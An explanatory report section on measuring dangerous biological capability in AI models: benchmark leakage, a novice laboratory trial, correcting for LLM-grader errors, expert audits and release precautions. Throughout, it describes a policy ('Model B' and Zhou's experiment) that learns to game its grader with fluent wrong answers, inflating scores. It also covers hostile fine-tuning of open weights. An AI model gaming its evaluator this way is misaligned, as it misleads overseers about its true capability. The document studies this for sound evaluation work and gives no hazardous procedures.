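Benchmark questions and answers can leak into training text, especially when anyone can download them. Wallace and colleagues deliberately trained on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions. This made sense because they were trying to maximise capability, but it meant WMDP could not serve as a held-out test. For their troubleshooting test, experts wrote up procedures they had used in the laboratory that could not be found online.

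A private set of similar questions can help detect leaks. If a policy's score rises on the public questions but not on the private ones, it has probably memorised answers. Someone with access to the 122 questions that Li and colleagues withheld could use them this way.

Short questions also miss errors that build up over a procedure with many steps, and long tasks can fail for reasons unrelated to subject knowledge. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, gpt-oss wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. SecureBio saw GPT-5.5 reason well about biology and then submit a program with faulty indentation.

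### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published test of whether such scores translate into human performance. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to language models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet only. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled a procedure for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

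The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five in the other group (6.6 percent). The difference was far from statistically significant (P = 0.759). In the group with language models, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, but this difference narrowly missed significance.

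So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without language models and 40 percent with them. At the success rate they observed, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The team therefore combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that help from a language model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is compatible with a moderate benefit, no benefit or some harm. Participants with language models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 recorded steps in the procedures. Both findings suggest a modest benefit, but they are weaker evidence than the main result would have been because the team chose the combined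 analysis after seeing the results.

This result contrasts with the benchmark scores, since the participants could use o3, which had outscored 94 percent of virologists on VCT. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts wrote the benchmark questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. About two-thirds of the original VCT questions came with an image, but 40 percent of the participants with language models never uploaded one. The models also often gave wrong sequences and reagents for one of the harder tasks. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video shows hand movements that are hard to describe in text.

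The participants had taken a four-hour course on using language models. People with more practice might have benefited more, although heavier use did not predict success at growing cells. The tasks were also simpler than a complete project, since participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials.

The models are now old. Most of the trial used o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and others of that generation, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. The results therefore can't show how much help a novice would get from a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

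Reflection AI ran a much smaller trial with newer models. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous virology project, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. The two models had scored within two points of each other on VCT. An expert gave nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users a score of zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one person's score of 56 made up about 85 percent of the Kimi group's total. Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help. Twenty people are too few to support that conclusion, particularly when one did so much better than the rest, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

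## Does the result overstate or understate dangerous capability?

A benchmark can show that a policy has relevant knowledge, but not how many of its written answers are correct. The evaluator still has to estimate what the policy knows from the share of answers the grader accepts. That estimate can be too high or too low, and a single training run can produce both errors.

### Old error rates and new answers

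To correct for the grader's errors, the evaluator can again use the formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to language models:

true accuracy = (acceptance rate − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate)

Statisticians call the denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate.

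After training, the grader accepts about 81 percent of the attempted answers from Model B, the invented geometry student that learned to write fluent errors. With the grader's error rates from before training (about 51 percent false acceptance and 10 percent false rejection), the corrected accuracy is

(0.81 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.51) = 0.30 / 0.39 = 0.77

The true figure is 11 percent, because the false acceptance rate has risen to about 80 percent. Even an evaluator who measured that rate again, but got a result one percentage point too low, would calculate 19 percent instead of 11.

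The same thing can happen with real data. In Zhou's mathematics experiment, accuracy stayed near 20 percent, but the share of wrong answers the grader accepted rose from 65.1 percent before training to 90.6 percent afterwards. Using the grader's error rates from before training to correct the final acceptance rate of 94 percent would give an estimated accuracy of about 92 percent.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of correct answers changes, provided the grader's two error rates stay the same. Training against the grader changes those rates. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a paper on calibrating graders, calls this a transport failure. The grader's bias changes even if the questions are identical, because the new policy answers them differently. The paper advises evaluators to recalibrate on the new answers or make no claim about the absolute level.

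Error rates can differ this much even between ordinary models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had graders mark answers to MMLU-Pro benchmark questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In mathematics, J for the grader Mistral Large was 0.40 on Gemma's answers and 0.52 on Qwen's. In biology it was 0.09 and 0.38, almost the same as Model B's invented values after and before training (0.10 and 0.39). One comparison that used a single set of error rates for both models confidently ranked the better model as the worse one. An evaluator could make the same mistake by comparing a policy before and after training using only the error rates measured before training.

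Periodic relabelling can catch the change, but it misses some kinds of error more often than others. *JuryProbe* (2026) tested a panel of graders that had no reference answers by gradually introducing new kinds of false claim. A fresh check against trusted labels raised an alarm in 9 of 10 trials when a tenth of the false claims had altered numbers, but in only 3 of 10 when a tenth had altered names or other entities. Without recalibration, the panel eventually accepted 42.9 percent of the claims with altered numbers.

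An evaluator can also update estimates of the grader's error rates during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* does this for false rejections by having a language model recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejected. False acceptances are harder to track on hazardous subjects because a subject expert has to check the accepted answers.

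### When the labels are better than the correction

Measuring the error rates again on Model B's final answers removes the bias but leaves a very uncertain estimate. If the grader has marked a very large number of answers, the formula from Lee and colleagues gives a 95 percent margin of roughly

1.96 × √[(1 − p)² × a(1 − a) / w + p² × r(1 − r) / c] / J

where p is the true accuracy, a and r are the false acceptance and false rejection rates, and w and c are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that experts have labelled.

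Suppose experts label 100 of the final answers and find 89 wrong and 11 correct. The square root is about 0.04 and J is about 0.10, so the margin is about 75 percentage points either way. But the experts' labels alone give an accuracy of 11 percent with a margin of about 6 points, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the grader's score and report the experts' count.

Even with a capable grader, the corrected estimate can be less precise than one from human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found this for all seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the corrected estimate from GPT-4.1-mini was more precise than human labels alone. According to their formula, a grader that is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers has to be right more than about 85 percent of the time before the correction can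 help.

With very few labels, the correction can also give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a film dataset with three labelled examples of one kind, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. A negative rate is easier to recognise as wrong than Model B's 77 percent, which looks plausible.

### Why 11 percent is not a ceiling

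Even an accurate count of correct answers can understate the model's knowledge. Most of Model B's reward came from fluent but wrong answers, so training may not have recovered all of that knowledge.

Training the same starting model with an answer key and the same KL coefficient of 0.2 would have multiplied the odds of a correct answer by exp(1 / 0.2), or about 148. That would have raised the share of correct answers from 2 to 75 percent. Some of that gain would be new learning, because a key also reinforces lucky guesses. The calculation also makes the generous assumption that Model B has some chance of answering each question correctly. Still, the gap between 11 and 75 percent comes entirely from the choice of reward.

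In Zhou's experiment, for example, the 4-billion-parameter policy solved only about 20 percent of the problems when its answer format left little room for reasoning. The same model, acting as a grader, solved 93 percent when it worked out its own answers first.

Correct answers confirmed by experts give a lower bound on the model's capability, after allowing for lucky guesses and anything the model learned during the reinforcement learning. An upper bound would require evidence that no other method could bring out more. A failed run can't provide that evidence, because the model may still have knowledge that the run didn't bring out.

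Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend simulating an attacker who modifies the model's weights. The framework, from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, treats ordinary tests as a lower bound on worst-case behaviour and these simulations as a source of tighter upper bounds. However, a simulation shows only what one team got out of the model, and a more skilled or better-funded attacker might get more.

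*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats worst-case estimation as unsolved. Results depend heavily on the training settings, and testing every combination is impractical. Most studies have tried only fine-tuning, although attackers could also merge models or remove some of their parameters. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, with published results from hostile fine-tuning done before release.

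### From correct steps to a working procedure

A score for single steps also has to be converted into a chance of completing a whole procedure. At 95 percent accuracy per step, that chance is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, for 20 steps with independent errors. But independence is only an assumption. Such a procedure contains one error on average, and the share of flawless procedures depends on how the errors are distributed:

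| Distribution of errors | Procedures with no errors |
|---|---|
| Every procedure has exactly one | 0% |
| Errors are independent | 36% |
| All errors fall in the same 5 percent of procedures | 95% |

A model that knows everything about baking a cake except the oven temperature would fit the first row, while one that usually gives a perfect recipe but occasionally misunderstands the whole request would fit the last.

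A procedure can also succeed despite an error. A cake will probably turn out fine if the cook adds the sugar before the butter, but not if the recipe leaves out the flour. If errors are independent and half of them are harmless, the chance of success rises from 36 to 60 percent. If the cook also notices and fixes half of the serious errors, it rises to 78 percent.

The same text can be much more useful to one person than to another. An experienced baker, for example, would question a recipe that called for a cup of salt, while a beginner might not. No score for the text alone can measure that difference. Experts quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) describe a similar difficulty in biology, where uncertain data and the role of tacit laboratory knowledge make it hard to measure how much AI adds to people's abilities.

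### A blind check by experts

The most direct way to measure accuracy is to have experts mark a random sample of the trained policy's answers. The sample has to come from all attempted answers, because the highest-scoring ones may include the most successful exploits. Mixing in answers from the original model also helps.

In a blind audit, the experts don't know which model wrote an answer or how the grader scored it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form showed people the grader's verdict, which could have biased their judgements towards it. If this happened in an audit of Model B, the experts could confirm the grader errors they were supposed to find.

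For a share p in a random sample of n answers, the 95 percent margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 100 answers and an accuracy of 50 percent, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Halving it takes 400 answers. If accuracy is near 50 percent, the margin for comparing 100 answers from before training with 100 from after is about 14 points. A sample of 100 would easily be enough to show that Model B's accuracy is far below its 81 percent acceptance rate, but it could be too small to detect a modest improvement. These margins assume independent answers, so 100 answers to ten questions would usually be less informative than one answer to each of 100 questions.

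Experts also make mistakes. If they accepted every correct answer and 20 percent of the wrong ones, an audit of Model B would report about 29 percent accuracy instead of 11. The scientists in OpenAI's protocol test missed many planted errors, so this is a realistic concern. An evaluator can measure the experts' error rates by planting known mistakes in the sample, and can have two experts mark each answer separately.

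An audit of hazardous answers also creates a security risk. Few people could tell the correct answers from the incorrect ones before the audit, but the marked sample shows which are correct, so it resembles the dangerous answer key that the evaluator wanted to avoid making. The experts need a secure place to work, and the evaluator has to protect or destroy their marked copies. Keeping only the totals would reduce the risk, but then nobody could recheck the verdicts. Dividing a procedure among several experts would limit what each one learns, but they might miss errors in how the steps fit together.

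### Acting before the answer is known

A developer may have to choose safeguards before it knows whether a high score reflects real capability. Anthropic faced similar uncertainty in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include stronger defences against theft of the model's weights and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

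In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections. Its policy required them unless the company had established that a model was sufficiently far below the danger threshold, and allowed it to "err on the side of caution". In a longer report, Anthropic said Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on key evaluations, so the company "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. It could relax the protections if later tests showed they were unnecessary.

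Precaution matters more for open-weight models because a developer can't withdraw the weights after releasing them. Tse and colleagues recommend acting at a lower measured capability than for a closed model, and reporting wider uncertainty about the remaining risk. They also describe options between full release and no release. For GLM-5.3, vetted security partners tested the model first, and the developer published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

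Another approach is to ask how much danger a release would add beyond that of existing models, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls marginal risk. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses this approach to conclude that Meta's release of an open model was unlikely to add to the risk of biological or chemical catastrophe. Wallace and colleagues also gave marginal risk more weight in their gpt-oss study than OpenAI had for earlier releases.

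Comparing two models cancels out a grader's errors only if the grader is equally wrong about both. If an evaluator trains only the new model against the grader, only that model's score will be inflated by grading errors it learned to exploit. The new model could then appear more dangerous than the other when it isn't.

Critics argue that acting on weak evidence can lead to the wrong safeguards. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for precise threat models and well-controlled tests, and warns against relying on or mandating assessments that lack validity or rigour. Soon after Opus 4's release, Ho and Berg (2025) questioned whether developers' tests measured amateurs' ability to develop biological weapons, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

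A poor measure could also draw attention to the wrong threat. almauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who argue that the field focuses too much on a lone terrorist making a virus and too little on states and organised terrorist groups. A test that measures only what a novice could learn from a model would leave that imbalance in place even if its grader were perfect.

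False alarms can also make real warnings less credible. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* notes that some people already dismiss insiders' warnings about AI as a hoax or a marketing stunt. But it also criticises biologists who dismiss the danger, and argues for a middle path between alarm and complacency. An anonymous biologist in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* warns that strong claims about biological risk, backed by poor public evidence, could lead to excessive regulation. The biologist says that safeguards like those on Claude Fable 5 at its release would block questions about coursework and personal health. Readers can't check the biologist's credentials, but Anthropic had acknowledged that the ASL-3 protections might affect some legitimate queries.

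Waiting for better evidence is also risky. *How to Solve AI Biosecurity* notes that a December 2024 review concluded that current models posed no immediate biological risk. By April 2025, OpenAI had judged that its models were approaching its high-risk level. A developer's assessment can change quickly, but the change doesn't prove that the danger grew, since the developer's tests may have had the weaknesses that critics describe.

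How strongly a high score supports precaution depends partly on how often models without the dangerous knowledge also get one. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has the knowledge, and an exploitable grader gives high scores to 90 percent of models with it and 80 percent of those without it. A high score then raises the chance only to 22 percent. If a careful audit passed 90 percent of models with the knowledge and 5 percent of those without it, a pass would raise the chance to 82 percent.

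With the exploitable grader, nearly all the reason for caution comes from what the evaluator believed before the test. Those prior beliefs may still justify a temporary safeguard or a delay in releasing the weights, especially if the possible harm is severe, but they are a poor basis for a permanent restriction or a public claim that the model is dangerous. An unverified high score is best used as a reason to start an audit.

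### What a published result needs

To let readers judge whether an estimate is too high or too low, an evaluator should disclose:

- The shares of answers that the policy refused and that the grader accepted, before and after training.
- The grader's two error rates on the final policy's answers, with the number of labelled answers behind each rate. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, as well as the difference between them, with confidence intervals.
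- The accuracy that experts found, how the evaluator chose the sample, how often the experts agreed, and how many planted errors they missed.
- Whether the experts judged single steps or whole procedures, and which errors they considered serious.
- The methods the evaluator tried, the effort spent on them, and whether they recovered a known ability in a harmless stand-in task. Casper and colleagues note that researchers measure the effort of modifying a model in several ways, including training steps and computing power, which makes results hard to compare.
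- Any assumptions that the evaluator did not test.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a good example of the last item. Its researchers measured a model grader's error rates on 164 pairs of comments from scientific reviews and used them to correct results for 65,704 pairs. None of the 164 pairs consisted of two human comments, and the researchers disclosed that they had assumed the same error rates for such pairs.

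Some details, such as the exact training settings, could help an attacker, so the evaluator may need to share them only with trusted reviewers, but can still publish the main result. For Model B, the evaluator could report that the grader accepted 81 percent of attempted answers, that experts found 11 of 100 random answers correct (a 95 percent interval of about 6 to 19 percent), and that the model may know more than those answers showed.
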